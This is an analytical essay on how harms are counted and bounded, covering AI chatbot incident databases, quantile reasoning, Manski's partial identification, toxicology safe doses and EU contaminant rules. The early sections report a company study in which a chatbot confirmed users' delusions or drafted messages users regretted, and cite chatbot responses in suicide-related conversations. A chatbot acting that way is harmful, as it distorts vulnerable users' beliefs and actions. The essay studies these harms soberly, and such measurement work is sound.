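The databases mostly record deaths, injuries and the resulting lawsuits, while the estimate of 2.4 million covers chatbot responses, so the difference does not mean that the OECD monitor missed 2,399,999 cases in 2024. Most bad responses probably injure nobody, and journalists rarely hear about a private conversation that ends without visible harm. Some of the failures may also be minor, since OpenAI counts any response that does not "fully comply" with its desired behaviour.

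Measuring under-reporting requires an estimate of how many deaths and injuries chatbots contributed to. Researchers cannot calculate that from the number of bad responses unless they also know how often such responses lead to injury. Epidemiologists sometimes estimate unseen cases from the overlap between two lists, but they could learn little from these lists, which are short and drawn from much the same news.

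Some deaths probably go uncounted. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who confided her suicidal thoughts to a chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. If nobody had read that conversation, no journalist or database editor would have had reason to connect her death with AI.

### How a low count can exaggerate a trend

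A count that misses most cases can still give the right trend, provided that it misses the same share each year. Recorded cases equal true cases multiplied by the share recorded, so:

growth in recorded cases = growth in true cases × growth in the share recorded

If journalists find 1 percent of cases in both years, their count is a hundredth of the true total, but its growth is correct. If they find 1 percent in one year and 2.4 percent in the next, a true 1.7-fold increase looks like a fourfold one. The share they find could plausibly have risen that much, because lawsuits and high-profile deaths had made chatbots and suicide a news topic.

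The databases and the point estimates lead to opposite conclusions about harm per use. The last column below shows growth in each measure divided by three, the estimated growth in relevant conversations. A value above 1 suggests that harm per conversation rose.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Growth | Growth ÷ 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, low end of harm count | 2 | 10,014 | 5,007 | 1,669 |
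| OECD, all matching entries | 8 | 77 | 9.6 | 3.2 |
| OECD, de-duplicated harm count | 1 | 4 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| OECD, de-duplicated cases | 1 | 3 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Estimated undesired conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 | 0.6 |

An official relying on the de-duplicated harm count would conclude that each conversation had become a third more dangerous, but one using the point estimates would conclude that the danger had fallen by more than 40 percent. Scoring low would therefore make chatbot companies look better on the level of harm but worse on the trend.

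The de-duplicated figures are too small to support either conclusion. Counting cases instead of people harmed makes the apparent increase in harm per conversation disappear, and chance alone could also produce the pattern. If five independent harms were split across the two years in proportion to the estimated 2.4 million and 4 million conversations, at least four would fall in 2025 about 38 percent of the time, even though harm per conversation had nearly halved.

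Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than levels because stable biases cancel out. That is right in principle, but news coverage may not be stable. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, tested this with driverless cars, because California requires the companies that test them to report every collision. They compared these reports with monthly counts from the AI Incident Database between 2019 and early 2025. The correlation was 0.123, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no linear relationship, and allowing for delays of up to six months raised it only to 0.199. The database had no incident in 54 percent of the months, though companies reported at least one collision in each. Some mismatch is unsurprising, since the database also included Tesla crashes under human supervision and a few events outside California,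 but it was still a poor guide to monthly changes in collisions.

### Tiers, abstention and probabilities

Mengesha and colleagues grade their evidence in four tiers. Tier 1 is direct measurement by an authoritative source, such as mandatory crash reports. Tier 2 combines partial sources, as in the chatbot estimate, which they give medium confidence. Tier 3 relies on experts to suggest a plausible range. At Tier 4, analysts abstain because the range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts cannot agree. The overall result takes the confidence level of its weakest part.

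An analyst can abstain instead of entering a low number. For wrongful US arrests caused by facial recognition, the researchers searched the AI Incident Database and arrived at a harm count of 15 to 71 for 2024. An assessor who scored low would have entered 15. The researchers also found a record of roughly 60,000 facial recognition searches by federal agencies over several years, but no inventory of searches by state and local police. They classified the trend as "Unclassifiable".

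A separate rule requires abstention on trends in database counts when either year has fewer than three matching entries. The AI Incident Database had two for 2024. The researchers nevertheless describe the counts as "directionally consistent" with their estimates, which gives the counts more weight than their own rule allows.

The final classification treats each estimate as the middle of a range. It assumes a 95 percent chance that the true harm figure lies between half and double the estimate, and the same chance that the true exposure figure lies between two-thirds and one and a half times the estimate. A computer then draws random values from these ranges many times, labeling a draw "Mitigating" if exposure rose while harm per conversation fell, and "Escalating" if both rose. Changes of less than about 5 percent count as flat.

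The published formulas give about 82 percent Mitigating, 14 percent Escalating and 4 percent flat. The researchers then lower their confidence further when draws point in opposite directions. They subtract 14 from 82, split the resulting 68 percent between Mitigating and Escalating in their original proportions, and assign the rest to Unclassifiable. Their published result is 58.6 percent Mitigating, 31.6 percent Unclassifiable and 9.8 percent Escalating.

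These percentages depend on ranges that the researchers chose by rough judgement. The model draws harm and exposure independently, although the harm estimate was calculated from exposure. An error in user numbers would move both together and leave harm per conversation unchanged, so drawing them independently overstates the uncertainty. However, the range of half to double may understate it, because that looks narrow for a figure based on deliberately difficult test cases.

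The method handles lower bounds sensibly. It uses the number of documented cases only as a floor and discards any draw below it. A floor of 2 has no effect on an estimate of 2.4 million, so poor database coverage does not lower the estimate. If reporting improved and the count came close to the estimate, the floor would start to affect it.

### What a company can see in its own logs

Researchers with access to real conversations can measure failure rates directly instead of taking them from difficult tests. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They and their colleagues studied disempowerment, which they define as a person's beliefs becoming inaccurate, or the person's value judgements or actions departing from their own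 values. This is a different harm, so the rates can't be used to check the self-harm estimate above.

The study separates potential disempowerment from disempowerment that actually happened, which the researchers call "actualized". Severe potential to distort a user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer, but each type occurred in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. The researchers calculate that at 100 million conversations a day, 0.076 percent would be about 76,000.

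Actualized distortion of reality appeared in 0.048 percent of conversations, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.045 to 0.052 percent. For actions, such as when a user sent a message Claude had drafted and then regretted it, the rate was 0.018 percent. The researchers found no actualized distortion of value judgements but caution that this does not show there was none.

Sharma and colleagues call the actualized rates a likely lower bound because they could see only one conversation at a time. A user who follows bad advice and regrets it a week later may never return to say so, and one who still believes a falsehood has no reason to express regret. Users rated conversations with actualized reality distortion more favourably than average, so a company that looked for this harm in complaints would tend to miss it.

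The procedure also lost cases earlier, when a smaller model filtered out conversations that looked irrelevant. The filter removed slightly more than 10 percent of the conversations with moderate or severe potential or risk factors. If it removed severe cases at the same rate, the true figure for reality distortion potential would be about 0.084 percent instead of 0.076. This loss is small and an analyst can correct for it, but nobody has measured how many users never come back to report what happened.

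"Likely" is the right word because classification errors can also raise a rate. The 0.048 percent amounts to about 720 conversations. If the model wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 of the 1.5 million conversations, that would add 150 false cases, and the published confidence interval does not account for such errors. The researchers warn against treating their rates as precise.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, particularly after May 2025. But users choose which conversations to rate, and the researchers point out that users' reasons may have changed. As models make fewer basic mistakes, users have less reason to complain about them, so disempowering conversations could make up a growing share of the feedback even if they were no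 more common overall.

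## What reporting a lower bound implies mathematically

When the size of a harm is uncertain, the best single number to report depends on how bad it is to overestimate or underestimate the harm. An assessor can assign a penalty to each unit of error in either direction and find the number with the lowest expected penalty. The assessor can also start from a reported number and work out which penalties would justify it.

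Suppose investigators cannot establish how many people died because of a faulty AI system. Their median estimate is 60, so the true toll is as likely to be above 60 as below it. Their uncertainty is lognormal, meaning the natural logarithm of the toll follows a bell curve, here with a standard deviation of 1. That gives about a two-thirds chance that the toll is between 22 and 163, which is within a factor of 2.7 of the median. There is a 5 percent chance that the toll is below about 12 (the 5th percentile) and a 5 percent chance that it is above about 311 (the 95th percentile). The mean is about 99, well above the median, because the toll can't fall below zero but could be several times higher than 60.

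### The costs behind a percentile

Let each death missing from the reported figure cost a, and each death wrongly included cost b. Write F(x) for the probability that the true toll is x or lower. Raising the reported figure slightly above x saves a per death if the toll is higher than x, and costs b per death if it isn't. The increase is worthwhile as long as a × (1 − F(x)) is larger than b × F(x), so the best figure is the one at which they are equal:

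a × (1 − F(x)) = b × F(x), which gives F(x) = a ÷ (a + b)

The assessor should therefore report the a/(a + b) quantile. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) cites a 1961 book by Raiffa and Schlaifer for this result. For the 5th percentile, a/(a + b) is 1/20, so b must be 19 times a.

| Cost of missing a death : cost of adding one | Best percentile | Figure to report |
|---|---|---|
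| 1 : 19 | 5th | 12 |
| 1 : 3 | 25th | 31 |
| 1 : 1 | 50th | 60 |
| 3 : 1 | 75th | 118 |
| 19 : 1 | 95th | 311 |

An assessor who reports 12 may never have weighed the two kinds of error against each other, but 12 is the best single estimate only if overcounting by one death is 19 times as bad as undercounting by one. That could be true for a newspaper if critics would use one exaggerated figure to dismiss a whole investigation. It is less plausible for an agency deciding how many inspectors to hire, though the ratio also depends on whose interests count. A count of documented cases can imply an even more extreme ratio. If there is a 1 percent chance that the truth is lower, the ratio is 99 to 1, and if the truth cannot be lower at all, no finite ratio makes the count the best estimate.

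The formula applies when an error twice as large is twice as bad. If the harm from an error instead grows with the square of its size, so that one error of 100 deaths is as bad as a hundred errors of 10 deaths, the best figure to report is the mean, which is 99 here.

Some common measures of accuracy favour low numbers even when nobody has chosen to penalise overestimates more than underestimates. Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price. A "statistician" who knew how the prices arose forecast the true expected value each day, while a "pessimist" forecast 0.05 every time. The pessimist had the smaller average absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, and an average percentage error about 18 times smaller. Percentage error favours low forecasts because a forecast that is too low can be wrong by at most 100 percent of the true value, while one that is too high can be wrong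 by any multiple of it. An agency that graded its harm assessors by percentage error would therefore reward them for scoring low.

### How low scores add up

Officials often want a total across many harms. Suppose there are 100 harms, each with a median of 1 and the same spread as before, and their errors are independent. Each harm has a 5th percentile of about 0.19 and a mean of about 1.65, so the 5th percentiles sum to about 19, while the expected total is about 165.

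The 5th percentile of the total is about 130. For the true total to be as low as 19, nearly all the harms would have to be close to the bottom of their ranges at once. With independent errors, that practically never happens, because some harms turn out much larger than expected and offset the small ones. The sum of the 5th percentiles is therefore far more extreme than the 5th percentile of the total, though a reader would naturally mistake one for the other. The gap doesn't close as more harms are added. With 1,000 harms, the 5th percentiles sum to 193, while the 5th percentile of the total is about 1,540.

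| Figure used for each harm | Sum over 100 harms | Same figure for the total, independent errors | Same figure for the total, fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 19 | about 130 | 19 |
| Median | 100 | about 160 | 100 |
| Mean | 165 | 165 | 165 |
| 95th percentile | 518 | about 200 | 518 |

Only the means add up correctly in both cases. Each median is a reasonable best guess on its own, but the medians sum to 100, which is well below any likely total when errors are independent. Scoring high overstates the total, since the 95th percentiles sum to more than twice the total's 95th percentile.

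Oil companies have this problem when they total their reserves. The industry's standard, the Society of Petroleum Engineers' *Petroleum Resources Management System* (2025), defines "proved" reserves, when companies estimate them with probabilities, as a quantity with at least a 90 percent chance of being matched or exceeded. For totals above the level of a single field or project, it recommends that companies simply add up the proved figures, but warns that the result "may be a very conservative estimate". McLane, in *Quantifying Uncertainty Related to Aggregation*, calls the addition "mathematically illegitimate". A simple sum is easy to check, but a total of low harm scores needs the same warning so that readers know which way it errs.

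The effect is strongest when the doubt is about whether AI caused a harm at all. Suppose there are 100 deaths, each with an independent 30 percent chance that a chatbot contributed. For each death, both the 5th percentile and the median are zero. An assessor who adds up either figure gets zero, but the expected total is 30, and the 5th percentile of the total is 23. Scoring each doubtful case as zero therefore hides harm that almost certainly occurred in the group.

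Shared errors change this result. Suppose the 100 harms all rise with one unknown quantity, such as the failure rate of a single product, and nothing else is uncertain. When that quantity is at its 5th percentile, so is every harm. No harm can be high while the others are low, so the sum of the 5th percentiles, 19, is now the 5th percentile of the total. *Upper Comonotonicity and Risk Aggregation under Dependence Uncertainty* (2024) describes such perfect dependence as a complete lack of diversification benefits. The expected total is still 165, so 19 remains a poor best guess.

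Real errors are usually somewhere between independent and fully shared. If half of the variance in the logarithms is shared, the 5th percentile of the total is about 40. The chatbot estimate by Mengesha and colleagues used the same 0.15 percent figure for every month, so an error in that figure would bias every month's estimate in the same direction. In an incident database, a language model's tendency to rate low would be shared across cases, but the facts that reporters missed probably differ from case to case. An analyst who wrongly treats errors as independent makes the opposite mistake to the one above and reports a lower bound of 130 when 40 or 19 would be right. SPE gives the same warning about dependence between oil reservoirs.

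Low inputs also compound when an estimate multiplies several factors. Nichols and Zeckhauser, in *The Perils of Prudence* (1986), criticised US agencies for compounding high inputs. If a cancer risk is the product of five independent factors and assessors set each at twice its expected value, the result is 32 times too high. Setting each at half its expected value would make it 32 times too low. Bogen (1994), in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*, describes the same effect for percentiles, where multiplying upper percentiles of independent inputs gives a more extreme percentile of the result. If five independent lognormal factors are equally uncertain, multiplying their 5th percentiles gives a figure that the true value has only about a 1 in 8,500 chance of falling below.

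Nichols and Zeckhauser worried mainly that exaggerating risks would distort priorities. If every risk were exaggerated equally, officials could still rank them, but the exaggeration differs between agencies and types of risk. Low scores can distort a ranking too. Suppose two harms each have a median of 60 and the same overall uncertainty. An assessor who estimates the first directly and reports its 5th percentile gets 12. If the assessor estimates the second by multiplying five equally uncertain factors, using the 5th percentile of each, the result is about 1.5. The second harm looks eight times smaller only because its calculation has more steps.

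### A threshold of 100 deaths

Suppose a rule applies above 100 deaths. The faulty AI system, with its median of 60 deaths, has about a 30 percent chance of having killed more than 100 people. But its 5th percentile is 12, so it appears far below the threshold on a form that records only a low estimate. With the same spread, the median would have to rise to about 518 for the 5th percentile to reach 100.

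| Median estimate | Chance that the toll exceeds 100 | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30% | 12 |
| 100 | 50% | 19 |
| 300 | 86% | 58 |
| 518 | 95% | 100 |

Officials who apply the rule only when the 5th percentile passes 100 are demanding 95 percent confidence. If only wrong decisions do harm, this makes sense when a needless response is 19 times as bad as a missed case. At a 30 percent chance of passing 100, responding is worthwhile if a missed case is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a needless response (70 ÷ 30). Someone could reasonably think needless responses are too harmful to meet that condition, particularly if the response would shut down a useful product. But they would have to argue for that view, and readers who see only the score of 12 can't tell that the decision depends on it.

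A lower bound depends on how well people have measured a harm as well as on its size, so worse evidence lowers the score further. If the standard deviation of the logarithm of the death toll is 2 instead of 1, the median can stay at 60 while the 5th percentile falls from 12 to about 2. Meanwhile, the chance of more than 100 deaths rises from 30 to 40 percent, and the expected toll rises from 99 to about 443.

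A lower bound can still show that a toll is above a threshold. If investigators have documented 130 deaths and the threshold is 100, the toll has passed it, and nobody needs to estimate how many more there were. To refute this, opponents would have to show that at least 30 of the documented cases are mistaken. A statistical lower bound above the threshold is nearly as conclusive, with a small known chance of error. Collecting only solid cases may be the quickest way to settle a decision like this.

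A lower bound below 100 does not establish safety. A lower bound of 12, for example, is consistent with a toll of 15 or 300. Showing that a toll is below 100 requires an upper bound below 100. With the spread used here, the 95th percentile is below 100 only when the median is under about 19. For any median between 19 and 518, neither bound shows whether the toll is above or below 100, so officials have to weigh the consequences of error in either direction.

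US agencies sometimes use bounds in this way when they can't put a figure on a rule's benefits. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes a method called breakeven analysis, in which an agency works out how large the benefits would have to be to justify the costs, and may be able to compare that figure with a lower or upper bound on the benefits. According to *Uneasy Case for Breakeven Analysis*, a reply to Sunstein, one proposed upper bound for preventing a harm short of death is the value agencies place on preventing a death, then $9 million. Under that bound, a rule that cost $12 million for each injury it prevented, and had no other benefits, would fail whatever the injury was. The bound alone wouldn't be enough to decide whether a rule that cost $2 million per injury was justified.

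### Reporting both bounds

An assessor can report both a low and a high value instead of choosing between them. The economist Charles Manski has developed a general theory of this approach, called partial identification. A quantity is partially identified when the data and assumptions narrow it to a range but not to a single value. Unlike sampling error, this range does not shrink to a single value as the sample grows, because the additional data have the same gaps.

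In the simplest situation, some outcomes are missing. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, splits the population into cases with known outcomes and cases with missing ones. If nothing is known about the missing outcomes, the share of those cases with a given outcome could be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent. Using 0 gives the lower bound for the whole population and using 100 gives the upper bound, so the gap between the bounds equals the share of cases with missing outcomes. This is why recoding CSET's 16 unclear incidents out of 99 moved the share of moderate or severe ones by 16 percentage points.

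Assumptions can narrow the range, but stronger assumptions make the conclusion less credible, which Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility." Assuming that the missing cases resemble the known ones produces a single number, but that assumption is often hard to believe. Weaker assumptions may be enough. For example, suppose the records of three doctors put patients' survival rate at 40 to 70 percent, 20 to 60 percent and 50 to 100 percent. If the true rate is the same for all three, it must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 50 and 60 percent. The lower bound comes from the widest range, so even an imprecise source can help.

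*Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (Manski and Molinari, 2020) applied the method early in the pandemic, when about 0.5 percent of people in Illinois had been tested. Without assumptions about untested people, the data barely narrowed the possible infection rate. The researchers assumed that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested ones, and that between 10 and 40 percent of negative results were wrong. These assumptions put the infection rate in Illinois on 6 April 2020 between 0.1 and 51.7 percent. They point out that the lower bound was easy to find, but that it was hard to find an upper bound that was both believable and informative. The same may well be true of AI harms, because counting documented cases is much easier than ruling out undocumented ones.

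Their work also shows that undercounting one quantity can inflate another. In Italy, 12.5 percent of people with confirmed infections had died. Confirmed cases left out many infected people, so that figure was higher than the true fatality rate, which the researchers calculated was at most 8.6 percent. Similarly, an analyst who underestimates the number of people using an AI system will overstate the harm per user.

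Critics could complain that a range as wide as 0.1 to 51.7 percent gives decision-makers no guidance. Manski recounts that the statistician William Cochran helped propose a similar worst-case calculation for surveys in 1954 but later judged the resulting values too large to be useful. Politicians may object too. Manski retells a story on VoxEU in which an economist offered President Lyndon Johnson a range and Johnson replied, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number". A former director of the Congressional Budget Office also expected Congress to dislike intervals, though Manski knows of no systematic research on whether policymakers can cope with them.

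Some decision rules need only the lower and upper bounds. Suppose a kind of AI fraud will cost the public between $12 million and $311 million, and a restriction costing $100 million would stop it. The maximin rule picks the option with the best worst case. Restricting costs $100 million whatever happens, while waiting could cost $311 million, so maximin favours the restriction. Minimax regret picks the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the extra cost compared with the best choice in hindsight. Restricting could cost up to $88 million more than waiting (100 − 12), while waiting could cost up to $211 million more than restricting (311 − 100), so this rule also favours the restriction.

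At a cost of $200 million, the rules give different answers. Maximin still favours the restriction, but minimax regret favours waiting, because the maximum regret is now $188 million for restricting and $111 million for waiting. If the agency can restrict only part of the market, and costs and benefits scale with the share, Manski's formula for minimax regret gives a compromise of restricting about 37 percent. An official who had only the lower bound and mistook it for an estimate would reject any restriction that cost more than $12 million.

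This only partly answers the charge that a range gives no guidance. Manski concedes that when neither option is better in every possible case, these rules can show only that a choice is reasonable, not optimal. Their results also depend heavily on the upper bound. In the fraud example, minimax regret favours restricting the whole market at any cost below the midpoint of the range, about $160 million. Doubling the upper bound would raise that limit to about $317 million, even if nobody thought a loss as large as the new bound was at all likely.

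A range alone can also leave out useful information. *Instrumental Variables* (2014) calls Manski's approach principled and coherent but warns that two data sets can produce the same bounds even though only one contains clear evidence of an effect. It suggests reporting the bounds for the whole population alongside an estimate for the part where one is available. A harm record could similarly add a best guess to its two bounds. Two death tolls might both have a range of 12 to 311, but one with a best guess of 200 is much more likely to have passed 100 than one with a best guess of 60.

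## Toxicology: safe doses and undetected contaminants

Toxicologists also report lower bounds, but often on the dose needed to cause harm. To set a limit for a chemical in food or air, they estimate the lowest dose that could plausibly do so. A lower estimate makes the chemical look more dangerous, so using a lower bound here scores the hazard high. When they measure how much of the chemical people consume, a lower bound makes the problem look smaller, as lower bounds usually do.

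### From an animal study to a safe dose

Suppose a laboratory gives a chemical to four groups of 50 rats, at daily doses of 0, 10, 30 and 100 milligrams per kilogram of body weight (mg/kg), and finds liver damage in 0, 2, 4 and 15 of them, respectively. The older way to interpret such a study is to find the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL), the highest dose without a statistically significant increase in harm. By the usual test, the increase at 30 mg/kg narrowly misses significance (p = 0.06) and the increase at 100 mg/kg is clearly significant, so the NOAEL is 30 mg/kg. The name is a little misleading, since 8 percent of the rats at that dose had liver damage.

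The newer method, the benchmark dose, uses the results from all the groups. A toxicologist picks a small amount of harm, such as damage in an extra 10 percent of animals, and fits a curve to estimate the dose that causes it. One simple curve puts the chance of damage at dose d at 1 − e^(−bd), and the best fit to these rats is b = 0.0034. The chance reaches 10 percent at:

benchmark dose = −ln(0.9) ÷ b = 0.105 ÷ 0.0034 = 31 mg/kg a day

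With fifty rats per group, the estimate of b is somewhat uncertain. At 95 percent confidence, b could be as high as 0.0048, which puts the lower confidence limit on the benchmark dose at 22. Regulators generally start from this lower limit instead of the best estimate.

They then divide by uncertainty factors, commonly 10 in case people are more sensitive than the animals and another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others. The safe dose here is 22 ÷ (10 × 10), or 0.22 mg/kg a day, which is about 15 mg a day for a 70 kg person. A daily intake of 0.5 mg/kg is 2.3 times the limit, although it is only about a sixtieth of the best estimate of the dose that harms one rat in ten.

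Weak evidence affects the two methods in opposite ways. Suppose the laboratory had used only 10 rats in each of the four groups and found damage in 0, 0, 1 and 3 rats, respectively.

| | 50 rats per group | 10 rats per group |
|---|---|---|
| NOAEL | 30 | 100 |
| Benchmark dose, best estimate | 31 | 32 |
| Benchmark dose, lower confidence limit | 22 | 16 |
| Safe dose from the NOAEL | 0.30 | 1.0 |
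| Safe dose from the lower confidence limit | 0.22 | 0.16 |

With so few animals, even three damaged livers out of ten at the top dose could be due to chance, so the NOAEL rises to 100 and the safe dose more than triples. Under the benchmark method, the lower confidence limit falls because a small study can't rule out a steeper curve. A small study would therefore help a company that wanted a generous limit under the NOAEL method but hurt it under the benchmark method. The benchmark method's response to weak data is the opposite of what happened with the death toll in the previous section, where worse evidence lowered the reported harm.

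Regulators also set limits when they lack human data. Deoxynivalenol is a toxin made by moulds that grow on wheat and other cereals. EFSA had no data on the toxin's long-term effects in people, so it based its tolerable daily intake of 1 microgram per kilogram of body weight on reduced weight gain in laboratory animals (Feraldi, De Santis and colleagues, 2023, *Evaluation of Statistical Treatment of Left-Censored Contamination Data*).

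### Whether the margins are too large

Critics of this procedure share Nichols and Zeckhauser's complaint that multiplying cautious choices together overstates the risk. Suppose each factor of 10 is large enough for 95 percent of chemicals, and the two differences in sensitivity vary independently and lognormally. The combined factor of 100 is then large enough for 99 percent. If the typical difference is threefold in each case, a combined factor of about 50 would cover 95 percent, so multiplying the two factors makes the margin about twice as large as 95 percent coverage requires.

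That result assumes that each factor covers 95 percent of chemicals. If each factor of 10 covers only 80 percent, the combined factor covers about 88 percent, and the "safe" dose is too high for the other 12 percent.

In *Dispelling Urban Myths about Default Uncertainty Factors in Chemical Risk Assessment*, Martin, Martin and Kortenkamp (2013) traced the history of the factors and concluded that regulators had intended them to be adequate, not to represent the worst case. They also pointed out that the results of a probabilistic calculation depend on the distributions assumed, and that nobody can say how much protection the resulting doses provide. The factors also leave no spare margin for people who take in several chemicals at once.

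Stacking the two factors does make the combined margin more cautious than either factor alone, but that doesn't show the margin is too large. The stacking objection also leaves out the starting point, a dose at which the study can't exclude harm to one rat in ten. If the curve in the example continued down to the safe dose, people no more sensitive than rats could still have a risk of about 1 in 1,000 at that dose. The usual answer is that low doses of most poisons do nothing because the body can cope with them, but regulators have often been unwilling to assume that for cancer.

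### Cancer and the straight line to zero

A chemical that damages DNA might start a tumour by altering a single cell, so even a tiny dose could carry a small risk. For such chemicals, regulators commonly draw a straight line from the lower confidence limit on the benchmark dose to zero risk at zero dose. If the rats in the example had developed tumours instead of liver damage, the slope would be 0.1 ÷ 22, or an extra risk of about 0.0045 for each mg/kg. This is an upper-bound slope, because a low estimate of the harmful dose makes the line steeper.

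| Assumption | Lifetime risk at 0.01 mg/kg a day | Cancers among 10 million people |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, upper-bound slope | 45 in a million | 450 |
| Straight line, best estimate of slope | 32 in a million | 320 |
| Threshold above 0.01 mg/kg | 0 | 0 |

Using the upper bound on the slope raises the estimate by about 40 percent. The assumption about a threshold matters far more, because the estimate is zero if the dose is below a threshold. No feasible rat study could show whether that assumption is right, since the expected number of extra tumours among 10,000 rats at this dose is less than one.

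The dispute is older and better documented for radiation, where the straight line is called the linear no-threshold model. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set out much of the evidence in a rule it proposed in July 2026. Among survivors of the atomic bombings, the risk of solid cancers rises in proportion to dose above about 100 milligrays, which for this purpose is roughly 100 millisieverts (mSv). Below that, ordinary variation in cancer rates hides any effect. About 20 percent of Americans will die of a solid cancer anyway. If a small dose raised that to 20.05 percent, researchers would need around 10 million exposed people and as many unexposed people to have a good chance of detecting the increase.

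Industry groups emphasise how weak the evidence is at low doses. *New approach to very low radiation doses needed, says nuclear industry* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the World Nuclear Association, a trade body, sees clear evidence of harm only above about 100 mSv. The association accepts the linear model as the best current basis for protection, but says it does not reliably indicate risk at very low doses. This view has biological support, since cells can repair damaged DNA. In 1977 the International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose recommendations many regulators follow, described the assumption that risk is proportional to dose as deliberately cautious and warned that the true risk at low doses might be smaller.

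Still, the lack of clear evidence of harm below 100 mSv does not show that there is a threshold at that dose. The NRC cites a 2020 analysis of low-dose studies suggesting that any threshold would be no higher than 10 mSv. In an earlier paper, NRC staff argued that there could be a threshold only if DNA repair worked perfectly at low doses or a single track of radiation could do no damage, and they judged this unlikely. In 2021 the agency also rejected petitions arguing that low doses are good for people. The model in use isn't always the steepest line that the data allow, because scientists often reduce the slope at low doses to account for repair.

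The evidence therefore favors some risk below 100 mSv over none, but the size of that risk at a fraction of a millisievert is very uncertain. Multiplying such a small risk by millions of people and reporting the result as a death count treats a cautious assumption as a measurement.

### When the laboratory finds nothing

The problem of undetected contaminants arises again in measuring exposure. A laboratory's limit of quantification is the lowest concentration that its method can measure with reasonable confidence. Suppose the limit is 0.2 and the laboratory tests ten food samples. Seven are below the limit, and the other three contain 0.5, 0.6 and 1.0. The three measured values add up to 2.1, but the average for all ten samples depends on what the analyst enters for the other seven.

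| Treatment | Entered for each of the seven | Total | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 0 | 2.1 | 0.21 |
| Middle bound | 0.1 | 2.8 | 0.28 |
| Upper bound | 0.2 | 3.5 | 0.35 |

If the law allows an average of 0.3, the food exceeds the limit only under the upper bound. If a more sensitive test, able to measure down to 0.02, still found nothing in the seven samples, the upper bound would fall to 0.22, which is within the limit. A producer therefore has a reason to pay for that test if judged by the upper bound, but not if judged by the lower bound, because a more sensitive test could only raise the lower-bound average or leave it unchanged.

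Real data can be messier because laboratories have different limits. Feraldi and colleagues studied 208 samples of pasta and pasta substitutes, using laboratories whose limits ranged from 26 to 500 micrograms of deoxynivalenol per kilogram. In 77 samples, the toxin was not measurable. The mean of the other samples was 207 micrograms per kilogram, which is far too high for the whole set because it leaves out the cleaner samples. Counting those 77 as zero gave a mean of 128, and counting them at each laboratory's limit gave 161. Using half the limit would give about 144.

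As an alternative, the researchers fitted several statistical distributions to the data and drew 100 plausible values for each undetected result. This gave a mean of 139, with a 95 percent interval of 137 to 142. The interval covers only the uncertainty from estimating the undetected values, so the average for all pasta could easily lie outside it. Feraldi and colleagues prefer this method because substituting a fixed number biases the result and makes invented values look like observed ones. For the mean, though, substituting half the detection limit gave a result within 4 percent of theirs.

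Five samples were tested with the least sensitive method, which could not measure amounts below 500 micrograms, and none had a measurable amount. The upper bound counts each of these samples as 500 and the lower bound counts each as zero, which accounts for more than a third of the gap between the two means. Under the lower bound, pasta with 499 micrograms would score the same as clean pasta.

These differences can change whether a diet looks safe. EFSA's tolerable intake for a child who weighs 15 kilograms is 15 micrograms a day. A hundred grams of average pasta contains 12.8 micrograms under the lower bound, 13.9 with the fitted values and 16.1 under the upper bound. A child who eats that much every day exceeds the limit from pasta alone only under the upper bound, and bread or breakfast cereal would add to the total.

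A food laboratory reports its limit of quantification, so anyone can recalculate the average with another bound. An AI incident rated "Negligible" for lack of information has no such reported limit, so a reader can't work out how much harm there might have been.

### Which bound European food law uses

*Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/915* (2023) sets maximum levels for contaminants in food and bans the sale of food that exceeds them. Some limits apply to the sum of several related substances. For these, the regulation often specifies what value to enter for a substance that the laboratory could not quantify.

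| Entry for an unquantified substance | Groups of contaminants |
|---|---|
| The limit of quantification (upper bound) | Dioxins and PCBs, which are persistent industrial pollutants |
| Zero (lower bound) | Toxins from fungi: aflatoxins, fumonisins, ergot alkaloids, T-2 and HT-2 |
| Zero (lower bound) | Toxins and drugs from plants: tropane, pyrrolizidine and opium alkaloids, THC equivalents |
| Zero (lower bound) | Industrial and processing chemicals: PFAS, polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons (PAHs), 3-MCPD with its fatty acid esters |

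Eggs can pass or fail a safety limit depending on how a laboratory counts contaminants it can't quantify. The limit for the sum of four PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals, is 1.7 micrograms per kilogram. Suppose a laboratory measures 0.9 of one and 0.6 of another, and can't quantify the other two because each is below its quantification limit of 0.2. The regulation requires the lower bound, which counts those two as zero, so the sum is 1.5 and the eggs can be sold. The upper bound would count each as 0.2, which would raise the sum to 1.9 and keep the eggs off the market.

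The regulation gives no reason for using the lower bound for some substances and the upper bound for others, and the obvious explanations fit only partly. Danger alone doesn't explain the choice, because aflatoxins cause liver cancer and still get the lower bound. Avoiding false alarms is a more plausible reason. The limit for pyrrolizidine alkaloids covers 21 named substances and sometimes more. If a laboratory could measure each one only down to 5 micrograms per kilogram, clean tea for infants would have an upper-bound sum of at least 105, above the limit of 75, and would be banned only because the instruments weren't sensitive enough.

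Yet the limit for dioxins alone covers 17 substances, and the combined limit for dioxins and dioxin-like PCBs covers 29, so both limits should have the same problem. An upper bound is workable for them only if laboratories can measure amounts far below the legal limit. Perhaps they can, after decades of attention to dioxins. The upper bound would then do little harm to honest producers and would stop anyone from passing with an insensitive test. If this guess is right, the choice of bound depends on how good the measurements are as well as on the danger.

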